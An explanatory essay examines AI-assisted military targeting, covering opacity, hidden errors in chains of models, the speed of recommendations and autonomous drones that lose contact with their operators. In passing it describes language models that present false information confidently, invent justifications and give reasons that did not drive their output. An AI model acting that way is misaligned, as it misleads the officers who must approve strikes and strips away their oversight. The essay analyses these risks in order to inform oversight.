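# Risks of AI-assisted military decision-making: opacity, unseen errors and speed beyond human cognition

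## What military decisions are made with the help of AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to plan maintenance, translate intercepted radio traffic and route supplies, among other jobs. Most of the public argument is about decisions on what to attack, with which weapon and when. An AI decision-support system can inform these decisions by analysing information and recommending targets or actions, while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

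*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when developers built it from decision trees, which are long, branching sets of if-then rules written by hand. Developers now use machine learning, in which the software picks up patterns from large amounts of data. This allows it to handle material such as video or speech, for which nobody could write out the rules.

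*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists six functions of a modern decision-support system. It takes in data of every kind, from sensor readings to briefing slides; produces information suited to the user's role; lets users build their own displays; automates some of the steps that carry out a decision; gives users a shared store of knowledge; and connects to older military systems so users don't have to retype coordinates. For example, an air-defence officer might get a list of approaching aircraft and the units able to intercept them, while a supply officer using the same store might get a list of the artillery units most likely to run short of shells.

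### The targeting cycle

An attack has several steps: finding a possible target, checking it, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. Soldiers often call this series the kill chain. "Targeting cycle" is more neutral and probably better, since the last step informs the first. Armed forces divide the steps differently. *What is the kill chain*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

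Finding a potential target starts with drone and satellite footage, and there is far more of it than analysts can watch. Object-detection software scans the images and marks whatever resembles a tank, a gun or a group of soldiers. The ministry says this saves up to 90 percent of an analyst's time. Fixing means establishing the object's exact coordinates and confirming its status. Fusion software helps by comparing the image with other evidence, such as a radar return, an intercepted call or a civilian's report, and linking the items that seem to concern the same object. Tracking means following the object as it moves, mostly by running detection software on a continuous video stream.

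At the target step, the software begins to make recommendations. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an invented example in which analysts ask a system for the priority targets in an area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and local people's social media posts about troop movements. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft or guns with suitable munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already in position. The new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance of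 the target escaping against the added danger to bystanders. People make the final decision, but nearly all the information they weigh, including the estimate of civilian harm, comes from the software.

Engagement is the step that armed forces most insist on keeping for people. Once someone has approved a strike, though, software can send the target data and the firing order straight to an artillery unit. The last step in the cycle is assessment. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the system American forces used against Iran in 2026 can review damage reports after a strike and produce a new target list within minutes.

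Planning for large air campaigns is much slower. The planning cycle, which dates from the Vietnam War, takes 72 hours because planners must match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft, and each aircraft to a crew, an escort and a tanker. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planners compiling the target list in Excel and PowerPoint, with growing discrepancies between the copies at different headquarters. They think AI could help most with managing that list, allocating aircraft (a scheduling problem much like a parcel company's) and writing the long, rigidly formatted orders. These are proposals, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not expect software to replace mission planners' judgement.

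A system that appears as a single tool on screen is usually several. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described a chain of different algorithms, each with its own flaws and each feeding into the others. If the detection software mislabels a school bus as a troop carrier, the fusion software receives that label, and the ranking software ranks the bus as a troop carrier.

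### How the software produces an output

These systems mainly use image classification and large language models. Both rely on statistical patterns in data rather than on human-written definitions of objects such as tanks.

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A classifier multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers until it has one score for each category on its list. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. During training, developers feed in pictures that people have already labelled, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts every weight slightly to bring the scores closer to the labels. After enough rounds, the scores are right for most pictures that resemble the training pictures. Detection software scores many patches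 of an image in the same way and also estimates where to draw a box around each object.

The percentage on the screen measures how a picture compares with the training pictures. Suppose a classifier has three categories, tank, lorry and bus, and gives a picture raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The usual formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by the total. That gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7 out of 64.7, or roughly 84, 11 and 4 percent, and the user sees a box marked "tank, 84%". The same classifier has no category for a combine harvester, but the percentages must still add up to 100, so a harvester comes out as some mixture of tank, lorry and bus. Real systems have more categories, and many suppress results below a cut-off, but only testing in the conditions at hand can show whether a label marked 84% is right 84 times in 100.

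It is hard to judge from outside how much training data is enough. Wood and colleagues calculate that the more than 800,000 image frames used to train the software of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, amount to less than ten hours of footage at ordinary video speeds. The comparison is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because software learns more from carefully chosen frames than from consecutive ones. Ukraine's developers have a set of 5 million labelled frames from real missions, and the ministry reports that software trained on it identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time, which would leave 30 percent unmarked. The figure also doesn't measure how often the software marks something harmless.

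A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, web pages and computer code, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Current models are very capable and can write software and carry out long analyses. But the same process produces both true and false sentences, and the false ones can read just as well. CSET warns commanders that language models may present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, and that AI systems of all kinds are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

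### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack as in, on or out of the decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a human supervisor intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves actions or intervenes after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) pairs these positions with American categories. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, roughly correspond to a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. The American definition of an autonomous weapon system, which a Brookings glossary reproduces, includes operator-supervised weapons, so a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator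 can override it.

How much a human decides depends only partly on what a drone can do. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator back "in the loop". Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets with no operator at all. Even the V2U is hard to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it "fully autonomous" directly after stating that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy.

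Decision-support software does not fire weapons, but in practice it can be hard to tell whether AI is supporting the kill chain or controlling it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told the military news site Task & Purpose that this distinction is the critical one.

Lavender is a system of the Israel Defense Forces, known publicly mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, ranks people by that score and flags the highest for possible lethal action. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a strike, so Lavender counts as decision support. But if the officer on duty approves every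 name, the people attacked are the same ones an autonomous weapon with the same ranking and cut-off would have attacked. The officer's approval makes a difference only if the officer sometimes refuses, and for reasons not already reflected in the score. Whether that happens depends on time, habit and information, and classifying the system as decision support does not guarantee it.

Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that even a careful officer chooses among options that the software has already framed, and that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover such software. The CSIS paper on autonomy proposes changing the definition to include any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read strictly,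 that definition would still exclude Lavender as long as a person approves its targets.

### Maven and Delta

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and first used to analyze drone footage with computer vision. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it and built the current system.

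A Maven user works from a map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models label possible targets in live satellite or drone video with yellow boxes. In the same program, the user selects one, compares the time to strike, distance and fuel of nearby forces that could hit it, orders the strike and watches the effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

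The language model is in another layer of Palantir's software. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary English, have it work through documents they upload and request possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, says it can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. The model has been Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir began bringing onto classified networks in late 2024. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop terms that restricted Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. In spring 2026, CSIS could not say which company's model would replace Claude.

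In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the change is due by the end of the fiscal year and that the number of users doubled between January and September. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites Bloomberg's finding that the revision opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

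The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. The campaign struck some 13,000 targets in 38 days, and officials credit Maven with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. That total does not separate targets the software nominated from those analysts had already listed and the software only displayed. The distinction matters for the strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day. Early findings pointed to outdated intelligence, and AI's role is unclear.

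Volunteers began Ukraine's Delta in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It grew one application at a time as units asked for tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, stream live video and send secure messages. Delta takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, networks of acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare equipment, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Avengers, the image-recognition software trained on those 5 million frames, runs inside Delta's video module and analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month.

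The CSIS paper on autonomy describes Maven as a shared picture of intelligence built for choosing targets, whereas Delta also tracks whose drone is where, which matters to an army that flies about 400 types of drone. Ukraine's ministry says that a person always makes the final decision to engage and that the system's autonomy is limited according to how serious an error would be.

### Why armed forces want it

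Advocates of adoption point first to the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from Maxar's satellites, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded around the clock, and nobody ever looked at the footage. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalls that his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Because the alternative is often no review at all, a detector that misses three vehicles in ten may still be a large improvement.

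With Maven, an American army corps used about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 in 2003. The reduction in staff is real, but it may look larger from inside the headquarters than from outside. According to a commentary from Georgia Tech (2026), AI can serve the whole targeting cycle only because countless people elsewhere keep it running.

Speed also has tactical value. Ukraine's ministry estimates that arranging artillery fire by hand took 15 to 20 minutes or more after an observer spotted a target, long enough for it to move or hide. In *Beyond Targeting*, one co-author recalls watching General Tommy Franks grow repeatedly frustrated during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because a newly urgent target could wait three or four days for its turn in the air plan.

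The last claim, that AI might reduce mistaken strikes, rests on a reasonable argument but little evidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that large staffs with rigorous procedures and no modern AI bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. They also warn that mismatched versions of a target list can get civilians or friendly troops killed, so software that keeps one current list should help. CSIS goes further, claiming that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it measures only speed and staffing.

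*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven's models in December 2017. It found no evidence that the models reduced harm to civilians, and recorded more harm after their introduction than before. This does not show that the models caused the increase, because the military keeps secret which strikes they assisted, and other aspects of the campaign may have changed at the same time.

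During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two of the three men inside, and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were friends on their way home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but its output did not show who was inside, so people had to judge that in the middle of a raid.

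The dangers of relying on such software are opacity, unseen errors and speed. Opacity means that the people concerned cannot find out why a system produced a given output. An unseen error is a wrong output that nobody notices before acting on it, and perhaps not afterwards. Speed becomes a danger when recommendations arrive faster than the people who must approve them can judge them.

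## Why is it hard to see how such a system reached its answer?

A targeting recommendation can be opaque for four reasons: nobody can read a rule out of the model, information about uncertainty gets lost as one program passes its results to the next, a government or company keeps the details secret, or the officer who approves the strike has never worked with the data. The remedies differ. A company could release its documentation, for example, but that wouldn't give anyone a readable rule for how the model reached its answer.

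### The model

Many older automatic weapons follow rules that an engineer wrote. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) cites anti-radiation missiles, which home in on signals from radar stations and jammers, and close-in missile defences, which judge a threat mainly by its speed and heading. If such a defence fires at the wrong aircraft, an investigator can compare the aircraft's track with the rule and see why.

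A trained detector contains no written rule for recognizing a tank. Its developers can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication without finding a description of one. A small language model today has about 8 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 250 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what the model had learned. Suppose a detector marks a farm trailer as a rocket launcher. The cause might be the trailer's outline, its shadow, or the trees beside it, if most launchers in the training pictures also stood beside trees, but no single weight represents any of these features.

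Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the training or time. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it, for example because the model learned its own weights and no one can tell which parts reflect a designer's choice and which reflect a pattern in the data. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Retraining makes these systems even harder to understand because a new version may replace the old one before anyone has finished reviewing it.

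Governments accept this opacity because complex models work better on images and other unstructured data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes a spectrum from models that experts can inspect to models that they can't, and says that performance on such data improves towards the opaque end.

### The chain of components

Most recommendations come from several models run in sequence. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir's MetaConstellation runs separate models over satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and lets users query the combined result in plain English. CSIS reports that in a Maven example Palantir published in March 2026, the platform passed detections from an outside AI system to a language-model assistant for analysis.

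Information about a program's uncertainty can be lost at each of these handovers. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program usually passes on only its decision. A detector sends the same word, "launcher", whether it scores a vehicle 97 percent "launcher" or 46 percent "launcher" and 43 percent "fuel tanker". The next program can't distinguish a confident decision from a near-tie, and the tidy format makes the label look more trustworthy than it is.

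An invented case shows how this could happen in targeting. On Monday a satellite photographs a long vehicle under netting, and the detector produces that near-tie. It passes on only "launcher", without the 43 percent for the tanker. On Wednesday the fusion software finds an intercepted call about "the big one" near the same village, and an informant's report that an intelligence officer has graded "probably". It links both to the photograph in a new entry dated Wednesday, which leaves out the photograph's own date. Another agency has copied the informant's report into its own summary, and the software counts the copy as a separate source. On Thursday an analyst asks for launchers within range. The language model writes that four sources place a launcher at the village as of Wednesday, and the ranking software puts it third on the list. The four sources are a three-day-old photograph that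 might show a tanker, an ambiguous phone call, and one informant's "probably" report counted twice.

Maven lets people check the labels that its vision models produce and switch between sensor feeds, and a well-built system could attach every score, date and source to each entry. Such a system might well be an improvement on PowerPoint. Public accounts don't make clear how much of this information Maven carries from step to step, or how often hurried users open it.

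A system built from several accurate stages can be less accurate than any one of them. *PASC* (2026), which deals with text-processing software, gives an example in which three stages are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent. All three are then right only 72.9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In practice, errors are often linked, which makes overall accuracy harder to predict.

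Some experimental evidence suggests that passing along how certain each piece of information is helps. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) asked language models to classify a picture from written clues, with and without a note of how certain each clue was. In one test, a vision model supplied ten clues about a scene, and the language model had to decide whether it was a park, an office, a supermarket or a coffee shop. Adding the vision model's certainty scores raised one language model's result from 0.61 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect, and the other two gained 6 to 7 points out of 100. In another test, human observers had marked features of birds as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", much as an intelligence officer might grade a report, and including those words improved results by 2 to 8 points. When the researchers attached the scores to the wrong clues,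 performance was 14 to 20 points worse than with the correct scores, so the models were evidently using them.

These were fairly small models doing civilian tasks with clear answers, and one of them gained almost nothing when classifying skin lesions. I expect the effect to go in the same direction in targeting, but it may be larger or smaller.

Shi and colleagues note that a single score can't show why a program was uncertain. Smoke over the target and a close resemblance between two vehicles might produce the same 46 percent, but the smoke calls for another photograph and the resemblance calls for an expert. The researchers propose passing on part of the model's internal state instead, which might help the next program, but an officer couldn't read it.

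*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) suggests automatically flagging any step that turns a low-confidence input into a high-confidence output without going back to check. This would flag the fusion step in the invented case, but also a lot of good intelligence work, because several weak reports do justify more confidence if they are independent. To tell the difference, the software would need data showing that the fourth source was a copy of the third.

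The language model at the end of the chain can also hide disagreement. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios. When reports were missing or in conflict, the models tended to fall back on the simplest available measures and confidently gave flawed recommendations. When 40 percent of the intelligence was contradictory, the decision score of the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Newer models may perform better.

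### Secrecy and ownership

Sometimes the explanation exists and somebody is withholding it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow opacity".

The term covers cases where someone in power could give the justification for a decision but doesn't. *Deep opacity and AI* notes that this can arise in any data-driven decision, with or without AI.

Official secrecy adds to this problem in military systems. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews a book by Ashley Deeks, who uses "double black box" to mean an opaque model inside a classified programme. Deeks warns that contractors may refuse to share their data or algorithms with the government, or may be careless or untruthful about what they trained a system on. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, adds that this makes it hard for the military to check a proprietary targeting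 algorithm for biases that lead it to mistake civilians for military objectives. In Maven, a government mapping agency has produced vision models, Palantir has supplied the platform and Anthropic the language model, so an officer who wants to know why a target is on the list might need answers from all three.

The US Army had a simpler version of this problem with NGC2, a battlefield command network that Anduril is building with Palantir, Microsoft and others. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) describes an internal Army memo from September 2025, which warned that "we cannot see what users are doing". The prototype kept no log of users' actions and ran third-party applications that the Army hadn't assessed, one of which had 25 serious flaws in its code. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found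 vulnerabilities in its own platform. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army officials now say that every application goes through code scans and technical reviews before use. Money and effort can fix missing logs and unchecked code, but they can't reveal how a model with 8 billion weights reached its answer.

### The people who know and the person who approves

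A system can also be more opaque to some people than to others. An analyst who labelled the training footage may know that the detector confuses tankers with launchers in snow, while the officer at another headquarters who approves the strike may not. Cutting a targeting staff from 2,000 people to 20 probably widens this gap, because fewer people will have read the original reports.

Armies obscured the basis of their own assessments long before machine learning. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites the American body counts in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and the figures went up the chain of command into charts used to measure the progress of the war. A later study found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success.

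### Opaque, unpredictable and unreliable

A system can be opaque, unpredictable or unreliable without being either of the other two. An unpredictable system is one whose users can't foresee what it will do, and an unreliable system is one that often fails at its job. People often treat an opaque system as if it must also be unpredictable or unreliable.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels. It may work every time, but nobody can foresee its exact route because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. If it follows one written rule, such as keeping the wall on its left, it is unpredictable without being opaque or unreliable. A mine that explodes whenever the ground shakes above a set level has a different problem. Anyone can read its rule and foresee that a loaded grain lorry will set it off, so it is an unreliable way of hitting only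 tanks.

To consider opacity on its own, Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a military system that nobody understands but that has done its job in every test and holds back when a target is unclear. Software from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, comes fairly close to this. It outperformed human pilots in several aspects of simulated dogfighting, and its designers almost certainly can't explain every manoeuvre.

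Opacity isn't always a fault, and for some jobs it may hardly matter. But it is hard to know how far to trust the test results. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give right answers in tests for wrong reasons, then apply the same logic disastrously in the field. A detector that has learned to look for trees will pass every test in wooded country. If people could read its rule, they would see the flaw at once. Since they can't, they have to think of testing it somewhere without trees, such as a desert.

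### What each person loses

A system's opacity matters less when the operator can check its output against other evidence. Wood and Rebera describe software that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator checks the video, sees no weapon and rejects the flag, so the software's opacity does no harm. But if the flag comes from a pattern in phone records, as Lavender's risk scores reportedly do, the operator may have nothing comparable to check.

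A commander needs to set limits on where and when subordinates may use a system. Forbidding its use in snow, for example, makes sense only if someone knows that snow confuses it. Boothby argues that commanders may assume equipment issued by their state is lawful within its documented limits, which moves much of the burden to the lawyers and testers who review it beforehand.

Deeks warns that those lawyers may be unable to trace the training data, particularly if a contractor trained the system. Boothby says testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make a system fail. It is hard to see how anyone could know the list was complete if nobody can interpret the model's inner workings.

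Anyone investigating a decision afterwards needs the inputs, the version of the model and a record of what was on the operator's screen. If the system kept no log, or the developers have since replaced the model, it may be impossible to reproduce the recommendation. Boothby accepts that people make mistakes too, but thinks investigators can usually understand a human error and learn from it, whereas with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. Deeks points out that Congress may not even know that AI contributed to an incident, and so may not know which incidents to investigate.

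### Intuition, informants and working dogs

Commanders have long relied on people and animals whose reasoning they can't inspect. A sergeant may be unable to explain a bad feeling about a road, an informant may hide their reasons, and a dog can't explain its behavior. Wood argues that trust in such cases comes from familiarity, and that people should act as "handlers" of opaque AI systems, much as soldiers handle combat dogs.

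This requires more than ordinary user training. Handlers would take part while developers trained the system, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it and be responsible for the result. Afterwards, they would help the technicians work out what had gone wrong. Wood thinks explanations could help, but that a handler mainly needs to sense when the system is likely to err.

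The comparison is reasonable for a small crew that works with one machine every day. Pilots and tank commanders notice that something is wrong before they can say what. But Wood concedes that familiarity alone doesn't make a machine's behaviour predictable and that some technical knowledge is necessary.

Wood also lists several differences between dogs and AI. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, but a network can spread a fault to many weapons at once, and an enemy may have planted that fault by tampering with the training data. Wood also doubts that a machine could show sincerity, as a dog can. An informant has a track record and can answer questions. A language model can answer questions too, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its recommendation.

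People also need feedback to become familiar with a system. A dog's handler sees immediately when the dog bites the wrong person, but an analyst who nominates a vehicle from a map may never learn who was inside. Maven also has more than 100,000 users, who could not all help to train its models. The handler approach therefore suits a drone crew much better than a large headquarters. Even the drone crew would have to relearn some of the system's behaviour after each retraining, because the new version might make mistakes that the old one never made.

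## What happens to human command when communications are cut?

A crew can override a drone only while it has a link to it. Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on radio, with one channel carrying the pilot's commands and another returning the camera's picture. An enemy can disrupt either. In a communications-denied environment, where jamming, distance or terrain cuts the link, the crew can no longer correct anything it got wrong or left undecided before launch. CSIS notes that most of today's unmanned systems then fall out of the sky or drift off course.

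### How the link fails

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone's receiver uses. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer beside the target is 1 km from it, the noise reaches the drone 100 times stronger than the pilot's commands. As the drone flies on, it gets further from the pilot and closer to the jammer, so the link tends to fail near the target, when a last human check would be most useful.

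Hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the Earth also block the signal. Over flat ground, the maximum range in kilometres is roughly 4.1 × (√a + √b), where a and b are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the pilot's antenna on a 10-metre mast, a drone flying at 100 metres can stay in contact out to about 54 km. Once it dives to 2 metres to hit a vehicle, the limit is about 19 km. A pilot 30 km away therefore loses contact during the dive even if nobody is jamming.

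Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who spent six months with a Ukrainian drone team, called ordinary pilot-steered drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Crews can stay in contact through a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming but adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance. They can also use satellite terminals, but these are expensive. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* puts the initial cost of Russia's simple Molniya attack drone at about $300, and that of a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite connection at about $5,000. Putting some of the pilot's work into onboard software is often cheaper than protecting the link.

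### What the drone can do next

Before launch, someone has to decide what a drone will do if it loses contact. It can abort, return, loiter, continue to a target a person has already approved, or choose a new target itself.

If a drone aborts when it loses its link, the effect is the same as if its operator had refused to authorise the strike. The software decides at most where to land, although that matters if the drone is carrying explosives over a town. Returning is harder, because jammers often block satellite navigation too and the drone must find its own way home, but it still involves no decision to use force. A loitering drone circles while it waits for the link to come back. Its software decides how long to wait, but when the battery runs low it must take one of the other options.

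When a weapon loses its link and continues to an approved target, part of the attack decision moves to the machine. A person has chosen the target, but the software must determine whether the object in its camera is still that target, and nobody judges whether the attack is still a good idea. This matters more the earlier the link fails. Little is left for the software to determine two seconds before impact, but if the link fails twenty kilometres out, it has to find the target again among everything else in the area.

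If the drone may choose a new target, people have decided only the area, the time and the kinds of object it may attack, and the software picks the actual vehicle or person. American policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a human operator makes that final choice. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, such as a column of tanks on a road, but an instruction to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley leaves the selection to the weapon.

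The cautious options also have drawbacks. If a drone abandons an attack on an artillery piece, the gun can go on firing. An armed drone that falls wherever it loses its signal may be more dangerous to bystanders than one that completes the attack its pilot approved.

### Finishing an attack that a person approved

Both armies use terminal guidance, which steers the drone through the last part of its flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen. The software stores that patch of the image, then many times a second finds the closest match in the latest frame and steers towards it. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres alone. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that the drones it used against Russian military aircraft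 in June 2025 relied on AI to find and strike their targets when they lost signal.

In the same month, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets, and generally needed some communication. Automatic target recognition now does more of that work. The Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, helps to pick out a target, lock on to it and follow it to impact. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) says the drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. By July 2026, Trench Art was reporting that autonomous drones were heavily attacking Russian supply lines.

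Russia has made a cruder version standard on the Molniya drone. Once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background and continues the attack if the link drops. CSIS reports that the software doesn't classify the object as a tank or anything else. If tracking slipped from an army lorry to a car overtaking it, the software couldn't use the type of vehicle to detect the error. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more expensive Lancets.

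Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of an attack the software flew. A Lancet operator described a feature called "Ira" that takes over on the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of Lancets hitting fast-moving naval drones thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

Published hit rates are scarce. Euromaidan Press reports that in a trial in the Donetsk region, all five launches of Ukraine's Bulava drone struck their targets despite camouflage and intense electronic warfare. That is encouraging, but a drone that hits only 55 percent of the time would still hit all five targets in about one such trial in 20. In 2025 Euromaidan Press wrote that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't reliably hit moving targets. The later attacks on supply vans suggest the drones have improved, but don't show by how much. A hit rate also doesn't measure whether the target was still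 the right one when the drone arrived.

### Letting the drone choose

Russia's V2U has been the main example of a drone that selects its own targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) describes a downward-facing laser sensor, which may let the drone compare the ground below with a stored map instead of using satellite navigation. CSIS reports that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile-phone networks, while those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. These later drones have no control signal for an enemy to jam, and Russian forces can't call them back.

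CSIS also describes a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves. They may have, but the V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, and Calibre Defence notes Ukrainian intelligence's finding that an operator can fly the drone using its camera. Observers on the ground couldn't have told whether the software or a distant pilot had changed the plan.

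The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from that drone and others found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images it used to navigate and, they said, the code showing which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

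The investigators were Ukrainian and their country is at war, so they may not be impartial, but Times reporters saw two of the drones and photographed the computers inside. The description "fully autonomous" is more debatable, because the investigators think an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks something there to hit, such as a propane tank. On that account, a person chose the petrol station, but nobody could see who was there when the drone arrived.

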